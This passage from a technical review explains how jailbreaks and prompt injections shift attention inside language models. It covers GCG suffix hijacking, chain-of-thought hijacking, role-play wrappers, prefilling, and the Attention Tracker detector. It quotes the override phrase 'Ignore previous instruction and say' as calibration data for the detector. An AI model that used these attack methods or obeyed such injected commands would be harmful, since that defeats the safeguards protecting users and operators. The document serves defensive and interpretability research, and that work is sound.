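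The same calculation on the model's reasoning gave the opposite result. In those two examples, harmful words received 0.7% of the attention to the reasoning in the failed attempt and 6.8% in the successful one. Lin and colleagues explain that the model has to return to these words repeatedly to work out a harmful answer. A successful jailbreak therefore reduces attention to harmful content in the prompt, but the reasoning may repeat that content and draw more attention to it.

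Length could also affect this comparison, since a wordier disguise lowers the harmful words' share of attention by adding other words. Averaging over the answer is a bigger problem, because a refusal and a set of harmful instructions will draw on different parts of the prompt. Some of the difference may therefore result from the model complying. Measuring at the last prompt token avoids comparing attention across different answers, although in a reasoning model that token comes before the reasoning.

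A third study kept the prompt fixed and varied the length of the reasoning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, designed a jailbreak that makes a model reason at length about a harmless puzzle before it responds to the harmful request. On Qwen3-14B, they cut off the puzzle reasoning at lengths from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. From the last token of the response, they measured attention to the harmful request and divided it by attention to the puzzle text in the prompt:

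$$\text{Ratio}^{l,h} = \frac{\text{Attn}^{l,h}(\text{harmful request})}{\text{Attn}^{l,h}(\text{puzzle text})}$$

Within each head, both sums have the same softmax denominator, which cancels out, so the extra reasoning can't lower the ratio by dilution alone. The ratio still fell as the reasoning grew longer, most clearly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40. This is consistent with attention slipping, though a model solving a puzzle might attend more to the puzzle's text whether or not the other request is harmful.

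Zhao and colleagues measured compliance on a different model, s1-32B, so they did not match each fall in attention to a change in behavior. In that pilot, the model complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests after minimal reasoning and 80% after extended reasoning. Their attack on GPT-5-mini showed no such trend, succeeding in 72% of attempts at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These settings control the length of the reasoning only loosely.

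### The harmful request's remaining influence

A model that pays less attention to a request may still represent it as harmful. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested plain-language role-play prompts on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured internal vectors rather than attention weights. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. They then compared this difference with and without the role-play and scored how much of it remained. A score of 1 means the difference keeps its full strength along its original direction, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains.

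The table below gives the scores in the late layers of the three models for which they had both successful and failed attacks.

| Position | Attack succeeded | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Start of the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

In successful attacks, the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained strong at the request but mostly disappeared where the answer begins. Lower attention to the request could produce this pattern, but the heads could also attend to the request as before and copy different information from it, or later processing could weaken the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism. Their role-play prompts also lacked the system message that the plain requests had, except on Gemma 2, which showed the same pattern.

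Loss of attention does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) paired requests that a model refused on their own with jailbreak versions that it answered. They had 176 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B. The jailbreaks came from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which a second language model writes the attack. The researchers found 21 attention heads in Llama 3 and 20 in Llama 2 that contributed less to refusal under attack.

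Yin and colleagues then split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from. They multiplied each token's attention weight by how strongly its value vector points towards refusal, then scaled the result so that zero is the average for harmless prompts and one unit is one standard deviation. In the heads that the attacks suppressed, the harmful request contributed close to zero, while the attack's context had a median contribution of about −1.5.

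If these heads had only moved their attention from the request to neutral text, their total contribution would have fallen to about zero. It fell well below zero, so the added text must have pushed against refusal as well as taking attention from the request. Attention weights alone don't show this, because the push depends on the value vectors of the text that gains attention. In another 17 heads in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, the same kind of text had the opposite effect, with a median contribution of about +1.5. Averaging over both groups would largely hide these effects.

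## Testing whether the shift in attention causes the attack to succeed

A token can receive a high attention weight and still have little effect on the answer, because its value vector may be small or later layers may not use what the attention head copied. To find out whether a drop in attention helps an attack succeed, researchers have to change attention inside the model and check whether the attack still works.

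### The dispute over attention as explanation

The objection predates prompt injection. Jain and Wallace raised it in 2019 in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly about small recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word and had a single attention layer just before the output. Most of the tasks were text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the prediction changes when the word is left out, and how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word's vector. Those two measures agreed well with each other but poorly with attention. In a second test, they replaced only the trained network's attention weights. They could often get almost the same prediction after shuffling the weights or searching for a set as different as possible from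 the original. They concluded that the weights don't faithfully explain the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but disputed the second because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. They also argued that several sets of weights can support the same prediction, so finding an alternative doesn't make the original weights meaningless.

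Wiegreffe and Pinter ran two tests of whether attention explains a network's predictions. When they forced the network to attend equally to every word, its F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting news stories. The network hardly needed attention for the news task, so shuffling the weights there couldn't reveal much. They also managed to train whole networks to make the usual predictions with unusual attention, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found. When a simpler classifier used the weights as a guide for classifying film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the unusual ones. On an anemia task, the two sets of weights worked equally well.

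Both sides' arguments imply that a fall in attention is not enough to prove a cause. The exchange also suggests a test in which researchers change the attention, measure the answer, and check that the model still works normally on other inputs. The last step is needed because attention weights that a model would never produce may simply break it. The objection to inferring a cause from attention is probably stronger for language models, where hundreds of heads in many layers shape each token and one head can make up for the loss of another.

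*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) shows that a model can pay more attention to a word without that attention affecting its answer. The experiment did not use prompt injection, but altered a model's internal vectors so that it named a false topic for the request it had received. Attention to the word for the true topic rose to between 2.0 and 3.4 times its usual level, yet the model still named the false topic every time when all attention to that word was blocked. Without the altered vectors, the same block made the model stop naming the true topic every time, while blocking other tokens with the same total attention weight did no harm.

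### Measuring contribution instead of weight

In June 2025, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif of Tel Aviv University published a measure that includes the value vectors. Their paper, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studies the adversarial suffixes that GCG finds. In each head, a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, once the head's output matrix has converted that vector to the size of the model's main vectors. Adding up the contributions of all tokens in all heads gives the layer's attention output at the last prompt token:

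$$Y^{l} = \sum_{i}\sum_{h} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, u_i^{l,h}$$

Here $u_i^{l,h}$ is the converted value vector of token $i$. The dominance score of a stretch of text $T$ is the fraction of this output that comes from $T$, measured along the direction of the output itself:

$$D^{l}(T) = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{h} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, u_i^{l,h}\right) \cdot Y^{l}}{\lVert Y^{l} \rVert^{2}}$$

The table below shows a worked example for one head, with invented numbers. The vectors have only two entries, and each stretch of text counts as a single token.

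| Text | Weight | Converted value vector | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.2 | (2, 4) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.32 |
| Suffix | 0.3 | (5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.60 |
| Template | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. The dot product of the suffix's contribution, (1.5, 0), with (2, 1) is 3, so the suffix's score is 3/5, or 60%. The template receives half of the attention but accounts for only 8% of the output because its value vector is small.

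The scores in a layer always sum to 1, but a stretch of text whose contribution opposes the total has a negative score, and the others then add up to more than 1. Each score also depends on the other contributions. If the suffix's contribution were removed from the table and the other two stayed the same, the request's score would rise from 0.32 to 0.80. A low dominance score for the request may therefore mean that the head takes less from it, or only that the suffix adds a lot.

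Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024. They paired 30 harmful requests with six kinds of suffix, all about 20 tokens long:

- random characters or words;
- an irrelevant fact, such as one about wombats;
- an instruction about style;
- an insistent but harmless order about how to begin the answer;
- a handwritten jailbreak that demands an agreeable opening;
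- suffixes from GCG.

The researchers averaged the dominance scores over the upper half of the layers. The GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of suffix, including the handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution nearly vanished in successful attacks. They call this hijacking. The suffixes were about equally long, so length can't explain the gap. The GCG suffixes also stood out when the researchers attached each kind to harmless requests, so much of the effect comes from the suffix itself, whether or not the request is harmful.

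### Cutting the path from the suffix to the answer

To test whether the attack depends on this contribution, Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout. They set the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights between them zero. In 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B, they blocked one later stretch of text at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. They then counted how many attacks failed, using a classifier that grades how harmful and useful an answer is.

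Blocking the path from the suffix to the final template tokens, which sit between the user's text and the answer, made almost every attack fail. Blocking the path from the suffix directly to the words of the answer made attacks fail only occasionally.

The near-total failure follows almost automatically from the layout of the prompt. The request comes before the suffix, so only the template tokens after the suffix can take in information from it. If they can't attend to the suffix in any layer, the last prompt token has the same information as it would without a suffix, apart from a gap in the token positions. A model that refuses the bare request will therefore also start to refuse the request with the suffix.

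The follow-up tests are more informative because they examine a path that the knockout leaves open. The words of the answer can still attend directly to the suffix as the model writes them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether this path could still make the attack succeed by forcing the answer to begin with spaces, punctuation, more template tokens or the word "Sure". Almost all the attacks still failed.

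They also began the model's answer with a full agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here's how to" followed by the topic. This is called prefilling and is itself a jailbreak, so some attacks should succeed without any help from the suffix. Even so, for most suffixes the knockout made over 60% of the attacks fail. The suffix must therefore do more than obtain an agreeable first word, and much of its effect passes through the template tokens.

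### Moving a successful attack into a failed prompt

Knockout tests whether an attack needs a path, while Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the information carried along that path is enough for the attack to succeed. They assembled 300 pairs of attacks, each matching a successful attack with one that used a random or GCG suffix and failed on the same harmful request. They ran the failed prompt, but at each template token they replaced the attention output in every layer with the output recorded from the successful attack. The model then answered the harmful request in most cases. Continuing the replacement into the answer increased the success rate slightly, with most of the gain coming from the first few tokens.

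If this patch makes the attention outputs at the template tokens match the successful attack in every layer, everything else at those tokens matches too. This is because each template token starts with the same vector in both prompts, and each layer adds only the attention output and the output of a feed-forward step that depends only on the token's current vector. The patched model must therefore begin its answer just as it did in the successful attack. The experiment's finding is that the answer usually stays harmful afterwards, even though the model can still attend to a prompt that failed on its own.

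The result supports the common practice of measuring attention at the last prompt token, at least for suffixes, since the state of the template tokens is usually enough to produce the jailbreak. It doesn't show which part of that state matters, because the patch transfers what the suffix added, the loss of what the request would otherwise have added, and any interaction between the two. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the knockout and the patching only on Gemma 2 2B, with one family of attacks.

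### Stronger hijacking and more general suffixes

Some GCG suffixes work on many more requests than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized about 1,200 suffixes, each against a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. If hijacking causes the attack to succeed, suffixes that hijack more strongly should work on more requests.

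For 350 of the suffixes, the researchers averaged the dominance score over a set of harmful requests and called the result the suffix's hijacking strength. They compared it with the share of requests for which the suffix jailbroke the model, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 100 suffixes, it was 0.62, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.74. There was no such correlation in Gemma's first and last layers.

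A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Hijacking strength accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The intervals are probably too narrow. The Gemma suffixes came from only 300 searches and the Qwen suffixes from 50, with extra ones taken from intermediate steps. Suffixes from the same search are likely to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than independent ones.

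When the researchers repeated the comparison using only attempts that the model had refused, suffixes that succeed more often still had higher dominance scores. This rules out the explanation that they score higher only because a high score is a sign that the model is about to comply.

They also replaced the dominance score with a measure based on the largest attention weights from the last prompt token to the suffix, and found a similar relationship. So for GCG suffixes on this model, raw weights and contributions seem to give much the same result. Further evidence comes from an attack that rewards attention to the suffix during the search. On average, it produced more general suffixes on all three models that Ben-Tov and colleagues tried.

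### Separating the suffix's gain from the request's loss

The knockout and patching results show that the suffix's influence is necessary and that the state it produces is usually enough. They don't show that the request's loss of attention matters in its own right, which is the claim behind attention slipping. The softmax ties the two together. When a knockout removes the suffix, the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to 1. If the suffix had weight $w_S$ in a head, every other weight in that head is multiplied by

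$$\frac{1}{1 - w_S}$$

In the worked example, the suffix had a weight of 0.3, so blocking it would raise the request's weight from 0.20 to 0.29. With a suffix weight of 0.9, the request's weight would grow tenfold. The knockout therefore both removes what the suffix adds and restores attention to the request, and either change could explain why the attack fails.

An experiment could separate them by editing the attention weights after the softmax, without rescaling the rest. It would apply the four conditions below to the same successful attacks.

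| | Request's weight as in the attack | Request's weight restored |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix's contribution kept | Ordinary attack | Tests the request's loss |
| Suffix's contribution removed | Tests the suffix's own effect | Similar to the knockout |

The restored attention weights would come from a run with a neutral suffix of the same length. If the attack fails when the request's weight is restored and the suffix keeps its full contribution, the loss of attention matters. If the attack still works, the loss is probably a by-product. In the bottom left cell, the request still has its reduced weight but the suffix contributes nothing. If the model refuses there, the loss of attention is not enough for a jailbreak without the suffix's contribution.

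Ben-Tov and colleagues already have a partial result for that cell. Their defense against hijacking shrinks the largest contributions after the softmax without rescaling the others, and it made many attacks fail. This suggests that the suffix's own contribution helps attacks succeed. But the defense can also shrink contributions from the request, and a change in one layer alters the attention weights in the next, so the request may regain some attention in later layers.

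In the top right cell, the weights in a head would sum to more than 1, which never happens in normal use. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection therefore applies again, because a failed attack might only mean that the edit disrupted the model. The experiment would need harmless requests, to check that the answers remain sensible, and a control that adds the same amount of weight to unrelated text.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, shows how to build such a control for a knockout. For each prompt, the researchers chose other prompt tokens, equal in number to those in the attacker's text, whose combined attention weight was as close as possible to that text's. The match averaged 98%. Tokens chosen at random would have made an unfair comparison, because the attacker's text received only about 8% of the attention, while the start token and template tokens received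 far more. The researchers also ran the code with nothing blocked, to confirm that the output stayed identical, and with the whole prompt blocked, to confirm that the intervention could change the answer.

The same design would work for prompt injection, with the original instruction in place of the harmful request. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes two existing tools for raising attention to an instruction: PASTA, which changes the attention of a small set of heads, and InstABoost, which directly increases attention to the instruction's tokens. But if a tool rescales the attention weights to sum to 1, some of the attention the instruction gains comes from the injected text, and the experiment separates the two causes no better than the knockout does.

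### Removing heads and redirecting them

Jailbreaks in plain language are harder to explain by a shift in attention. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, placed harmful requests inside four kinds of jailbreak wrapper, including role-play and a fake developer mode. They kept only requests that the model refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen2.5 7B, 130 for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 for Mistral 7B v0.3. In all three models, the wrappers drew attention away from the request to the same extent whether the model complied or refused.

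The two results don't directly conflict, because Gautam and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the request, while Hu and colleagues measured it from the last prompt token. They also show that a wrapper can attract attention without getting the model to comply.

In another test, Gautam and colleagues used a single wrapped request and sampled 100 answers from each of three models. Each model complied in some samples and refused in others. Because the prompt was always the same, each model's attention weights at the last prompt token were the same in every sample. Those weights can affect the probability that the model complies, but they can't determine whether it complies in a particular sample.

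The researchers then intervened on selected heads. Mild changes, such as shifting a head's attention scores or scaling its output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the model complied. Setting the output of the top-ranked heads to zero reduced compliance with jailbreaks much more and left behavior on harmless prompts close to normal, so these heads evidently contribute to the jailbreak. Shifting their attention scores had only a weak effect, which suggests that where they attend may not be the main reason the jailbreak works, although the shifts may have been too small to show an effect.

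Zhao and colleagues removed six attention heads that attend less to the harmful request as the model's reasoning grows longer. This weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than removing six random heads did. The result is evidence that these heads contribute to the refusal signal, which a correlation alone couldn't show.

Removing a head is a poor substitute for redirecting its attention. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that, for heads that attend to a safety prompt, the two have different effects. Yin and colleagues' measurements suggest a possible reason. A redirected head, unlike a removed one, copies something from the attacker's text, and in the heads they studied this text could push the model away from refusing. So even if a model still refuses after some heads are removed, redirecting those same heads might make it comply.

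### Causal tests of prompt injection

Few studies of prompt injection have intervened on attention, and fewer have done so head by head. The most direct test is a short analysis in *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B, taken from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with tools such as email and banking. Of these attacks, 28 succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. A handful of heads in layers 31 to 47 gave the injected text much more attention in the successful cases.

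When Chen and colleagues blocked attention to the injected text in those layers, the agent's tool call changed in 9 of the 28 successful attacks (32%). Blocking it in layers 3 to 27 changed the call in 4 attacks, and blocking it in layers 51 to 63 changed it in 3. They conclude that the injection takes effect in the middle band. But blocking the middle band changed only five or six more attacks than blocking the others, and it left 19 of the 28 unaffected. Those 19 may still have depended on attention, because the injected text could influence the model through the layers that weren't blocked.

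They also added a constant $b$ to the attention scores of the injected text in layers 31 to 47, which multiplies each injected token's unnormalized weight by $e^b$.

| Cases | Constant added | Factor | Tool call changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | −1 | 0.37 | 1 of 28 |
| Successful attacks | −5 | 0.007 | 6 of 28 |
| Successful attacks | −10 | 0.00005 | 10 of 28 |
| Failed attacks | +1 | 2.7 | 5 of 32 |
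| Failed attacks | +5 | 148 | 8 of 32 |
| Failed attacks | +10 | 22,000 | 15 of 32 |

The effect grows steadily with the size of the change, as expected if attention to the injected text helps cause the outcome. But most of the effect appears only with extreme changes. If the injected text starts with 5% of a head's attention, adding 10 raises this to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for the user's request or anything else. Adding 1 is closer to what a better-worded attack might achieve, and it changed the outcome in 5 of the 32 failed cases. Chen and colleagues report no control that applies the same change to harmless text. Each of these edits also moves attention to or from the original instruction, so they can't separate the two causes either.

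*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has better controls but doesn't isolate attention, because it pat

ches the model's main vectors, which combine the effects of attention and everything else. The study paired AgentDojo runs that shared a user task but differed in whether the agent had obeyed the injection. Copying the layer-20 vector at the last token before the agent's next action from a hijacked run into a resisting one raised the attack success rate to 65.4%. The controls, which used a random direction, a random vector from the same layer or a patch at another position, gave rates of 5.6% to 7.5%. Copying the vector from a resisting run into a hijacked one lowered the rate to 15.2%.

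The full swap locates a point in the computation where the outcome can still change in either direction. But as Yu and colleagues note, it transfers every difference between the two runs, so it can't show which of them matters. They also tested whether a signal that a classifier can read also affects behavior. On Qwen2.5 7B, they isolated the part of the vector that distinguishes instructions from data and swapped only that part between prompts that called for different tools. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. The classifier could already tell instructions from data before the layers where the swap worked. A shift in attention that reliably reveals an injection may likewise occur in heads that have no effect on the outcome.

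The closest study of single heads looks at batch prompting, where an application puts several questions into one prompt to save money. An instruction planted among the questions can interfere with the answers to the others. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) recorded every head's output on a comparison prompt and copied these outputs into the run on the original prompt, one head at a time. A small subset of heads, which the paper calls interference heads, had a large effect across five instructions and two datasets. Heads in layers 12, 13 and 15 stood out. Because the method replaces a head's whole output, the effect could come from where the head attends or from what it copies.

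None of these studies tests the important heads that Hung and colleagues identified. A direct test of the distraction effect would restore those heads' attention to the original instruction during a successful injection, while leaving the injected text's contribution unchanged. It would then measure how often the model returns to its original task. Restoring the same amount of attention in randomly chosen heads would show whether the important heads have a special role.

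## Building an injection detector from a few attention heads

A detector doesn't need to find the cause of an attack. It only needs a signal that reliably accompanies one, so even a by-product will do. Hung and colleagues built a detector called Attention Tracker from the heads in which the distraction effect is clearest. It gives each prompt a single number before the model starts to answer, and a low number suggests an injection. The procedure has six steps:

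1. Ask a language model for 30 random sentences. Hung and colleagues used GPT-4.
2. Make a copy of each sentence and append a simple injection, "Ignore previous instruction and say", followed by a random word.
3. Run the model that needs protection on all 60 texts, with "Say xxxxxx" as the original instruction. In every head, record the attention from the last prompt token to that instruction.
4. Keep the heads in which the clean and attacked texts differ most clearly. These are the important heads.
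5. For each new input, average the attention that the important heads pay to the application's own instruction. This average is the focus score.
6. Reject the input if its focus score is below a threshold.

An operator carries out the first four steps once for each model and the last two for every input.

### Selecting the heads

A head counts as important if its attention to the instruction on clean texts stays well above its attention on attacked texts, even after allowing for variation within each group:

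$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's mean attention to the instruction over the 30 texts in a group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $k$ sets how strict the rule is. Hung and colleagues use $k = 4$. The table below applies the rule to two invented heads.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mean (standard deviation) | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.50 (0.05) |
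| Attack mean (standard deviation) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.05) |
| Left side of the rule | 0.60 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.48 | 0.50 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Right side of the rule | 0.20 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.36 | 0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Result | Passes by 0.12 | Fails by 0.20 |

Head B fails even though it loses 40% of its attention to the instruction on average. Kawasaki and Lee rearrange the rule to show why:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{attack}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}} + \sigma_{\text{attack}}} > k$$

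The ratio is 0.40/0.07 ≈ 5.7 for head A and 0.20/0.10 = 2 for head B. The rule therefore favors heads that react consistently over heads that react strongly but inconsistently. It also excludes any head whose attention to the instruction rises under attack.

Even with only 30 sentences per group and 1,024 heads to choose from, a head is very unlikely to pass by luck. If both groups have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their means must differ by more than $8\sigma$, but the standard error of that difference is only about $0.26\sigma$.

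A more serious concern is that the 60 texts are so similar. They all have the same instruction, and the attacked ones all have nearly the same injection, so attention probably varies less than it would in a real application. A head with a wide margin on these texts may show considerable overlap between clean and attacked inputs in real use.

### Scoring an input and setting the threshold

The focus score is the mean of Attn(I) over the set $H$ of important heads:

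$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

The published code averages the instruction's share of attention instead of this raw sum. Suppose the rule has selected head A and two others, C and D, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.40. The attention values below are invented.

| Input | Head A | Head C | Head D | Focus score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
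| Ordinary text | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.60 | Accept |
| Text with an injection | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.25 | Reject |

As Kawasaki and Lee note, the average gives every important head equal weight, regardless of how much of its attention normally goes to the instruction. A head whose attention falls from 0.050 to 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.003 in both groups, easily passes the selection rule. But if the average covers three heads, that fall lowers the raw focus score by only 0.013. Using the share reduces this problem because it puts all heads on the same scale from 0 to 1.

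Hung and colleagues don't recommend a threshold, and their tests don't need one because AUROC covers every possible threshold. An operator has to pick one, and a poor choice can cause many errors even when the scores separate clean and attacked prompts well. When Qin and colleagues tested the method on summarization with Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC was 1.000, so some threshold would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. At the threshold they used, the F1 score was only 0.917. With equal numbers of clean and attacked prompts, a detector would get that score if it caught every attack but also flagged about 18% of the clean prompts.

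One way to set the threshold is to score a large sample of clean inputs from the application and choose the value that 1% of the scores fall below. This needs no examples of attacks and sets the false alarm rate at about 1%, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will miss.

### Results against other detectors

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on their five open models: Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They used five tasks and four types of attack from Open-Prompt-Injection, which gave 2,000 test queries. They also used the deepset collection's test set of 116 prompts.

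Attention Tracker was compared with four other detectors. Two, Meta's Prompt-Guard and a model from the company Protect AI, are text classifiers trained on many examples of attacks. The third asks the model itself whether a prompt is safe and uses the probability that it answers "no". The fourth, known-answer detection, tells the model to repeat "HELLO" while ignoring the text that follows, and treats the text as an attack if the model is unlikely to repeat the word.

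The table below gives the AUROC for each detector, as a range over the five models where the score depends on the model.

| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Known-answer detection | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

Attention Tracker was the only detector that did well on both datasets, and it worked about as well on the smallest model as on the largest. But some of the comparison is uneven, because when Hung and colleagues asked a model whether a prompt was safe, they used the same small model they were protecting. Qin and colleagues asked a separate language model and got an average AUROC of 0.985 on their own tasks, compared with 1.000 for Attention Tracker.

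Known-answer detection has a different weakness. Qin and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.98 on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral Nemo but exactly 0.500 on three Qwen3 models. They explain that if a model resists the injection, it repeats the secret word whether or not there is an attack, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. The test measures how easily an attack can hijack the model, so it gives little information about the text when the model is robust.

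### How many heads to use

Hung and colleagues varied $k$ for Llama 3 8B and measured detection on deepset. The head counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Selection | Share of heads | Approximate number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 0 | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| k = 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | 2.1% | 21 | 0.985 |
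| k = 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Discarding more than half of the heads makes almost no difference, and most of the improvement comes from cutting the remaining 438 to about 21. Cutting those to three makes no important difference. If the 116 test prompts are split about evenly between attacks and clean prompts, there are about 3,400 pairs of one attack and one clean prompt to rank, so a difference of 0.001 is only three or four pairs. The single head left at $k = 5$ does worse than three heads, probably because no other heads average out its errors.

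Hung and colleagues compared values of $k$ on one of the two datasets they use for their main results, so the comparison isn't an independent check that 4 is the best value. Since $k = 3$ works equally well here, choosing 4 over 3 can't have inflated the results much. The choice may matter more on another model, because $k = 4$ leaves Llama 3 only two heads away from the drop at $k = 5$. If the rule selects very few heads, an operator could lower $k$ to 3 for some redundancy.

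The rule can select more heads on newer models. Gupta and Tembey used the same method with $k = 4$ and got 19 heads on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They could search only ten layers of the Qwen model, a hybrid in which every fourth layer uses full attention, because the other layers have no comparable weights.

### Where the important heads are

In all five original models, most of the important heads are in the first few layers or the middle layers. Hung and colleagues suggest that heads in these layers may have more influence on whether a model follows instructions. Their map can't establish this, because it shows only how well each head separates clean from attacked texts.

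Qin and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. For summarization with Mistral Nemo, their classifier for detecting an injection used seven heads, mostly in shallow layers. All seven attended less to the instruction when an injection was present. Their classifier for predicting whether the attack would succeed used 149 heads, mainly in the middle and deep layers. The early heads may therefore respond to a command in the data before later layers determine whether the model follows it.

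### What the focus score measures

A low "focus score" could mean that the model is neglecting its task, as the name suggests, or only that the data contains a command, whether or not the model follows it. These explanations predict different scores when the model has no task to neglect, and when the data contains an injection that the model ignores.

The deepset test covers the first case, because its only instruction was a dummy one, and even a nonsense string worked in its place (AUROC 0.967). Whether the dummy text was a command made little difference. Of the 14 texts that Hung and colleagues tried, the seven commands, such as "Tell me a joke", had an average AUROC of 0.947, the two questions averaged 0.963, and the five that were neither commands nor questions averaged 0.946.

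Hung and colleagues observe that explicit orders about the output, such as "Say xxxxxx", tend to give higher scores. That order gives the best result, 0.979, but a statement that CNN is a news channel and website gives the second best, 0.972. With so few test prompts, differences of this size mean little. On deepset, then, the score responds to something in the data, most likely commands, although the attacks and harmless prompts may also differ in length or style.

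In the second case, the presence of a command would predict a low score, as Qin and colleagues found when Qwen3-8B resisted every attack. They also tested whether their presence classifier's score could identify the attacks that would succeed. It ranked a successful attack above a failed one 70.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on attack outcomes.

In Gupta and Tembey's tests, the attention score detected successful attacks much better than failed ones, which the presence of commands alone can't easily explain. They ran the same comparison with PIShield, a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to tell injected prompts from clean ones, and it detected failed attacks better than successful ones. The table below gives the AUROC for each group of attacks.

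| Model | Detector | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Attention Tracker | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | PIShield | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

If the attention score only detected commands, it should behave like PIShield. Gupta and Tembey suggest that obvious injections are easy for a presence classifier to recognise and for the model to reject, while the attention score more closely reflects whether the injected text shapes the answer. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to catch every injection. The last column shows that, over all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was far below the near-perfect figures of the earlier tests.

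Both sets of results would make sense if the score measures how much attention the data draws away from the instruction just as the answer begins. Qin and colleagues put every injection at the end of the data, and each one ordered the model to output an exact string and nothing else. Such an order could draw attention away from the instruction in the important heads even if later layers keep the model from following it. Blunt wording can't fully explain the difference, though, because Gupta and Tembey's failed attacks also include explicit orders to ignore all previous instructions. The position of the injection, the type of task and the age of the models could all contribute, but neither study varied them separately.

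How an operator should handle a flagged input depends on whether the score detects an injection or predicts that it will succeed. In Qin and colleagues' sentiment task, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks even under the most basic instruction. A detector that blocks every injection would refuse all 322, although the model would have done its proper task. Their system, BASIS, blocks an input only if one classifier finds an injection and another predicts that it will succeed. In this test, it refused 12.4% of the resisted attacks (about 40) and let through 8 successful ones. Training the second classifier requires running the model on many attacks and recording which succeed.

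### Access and memory

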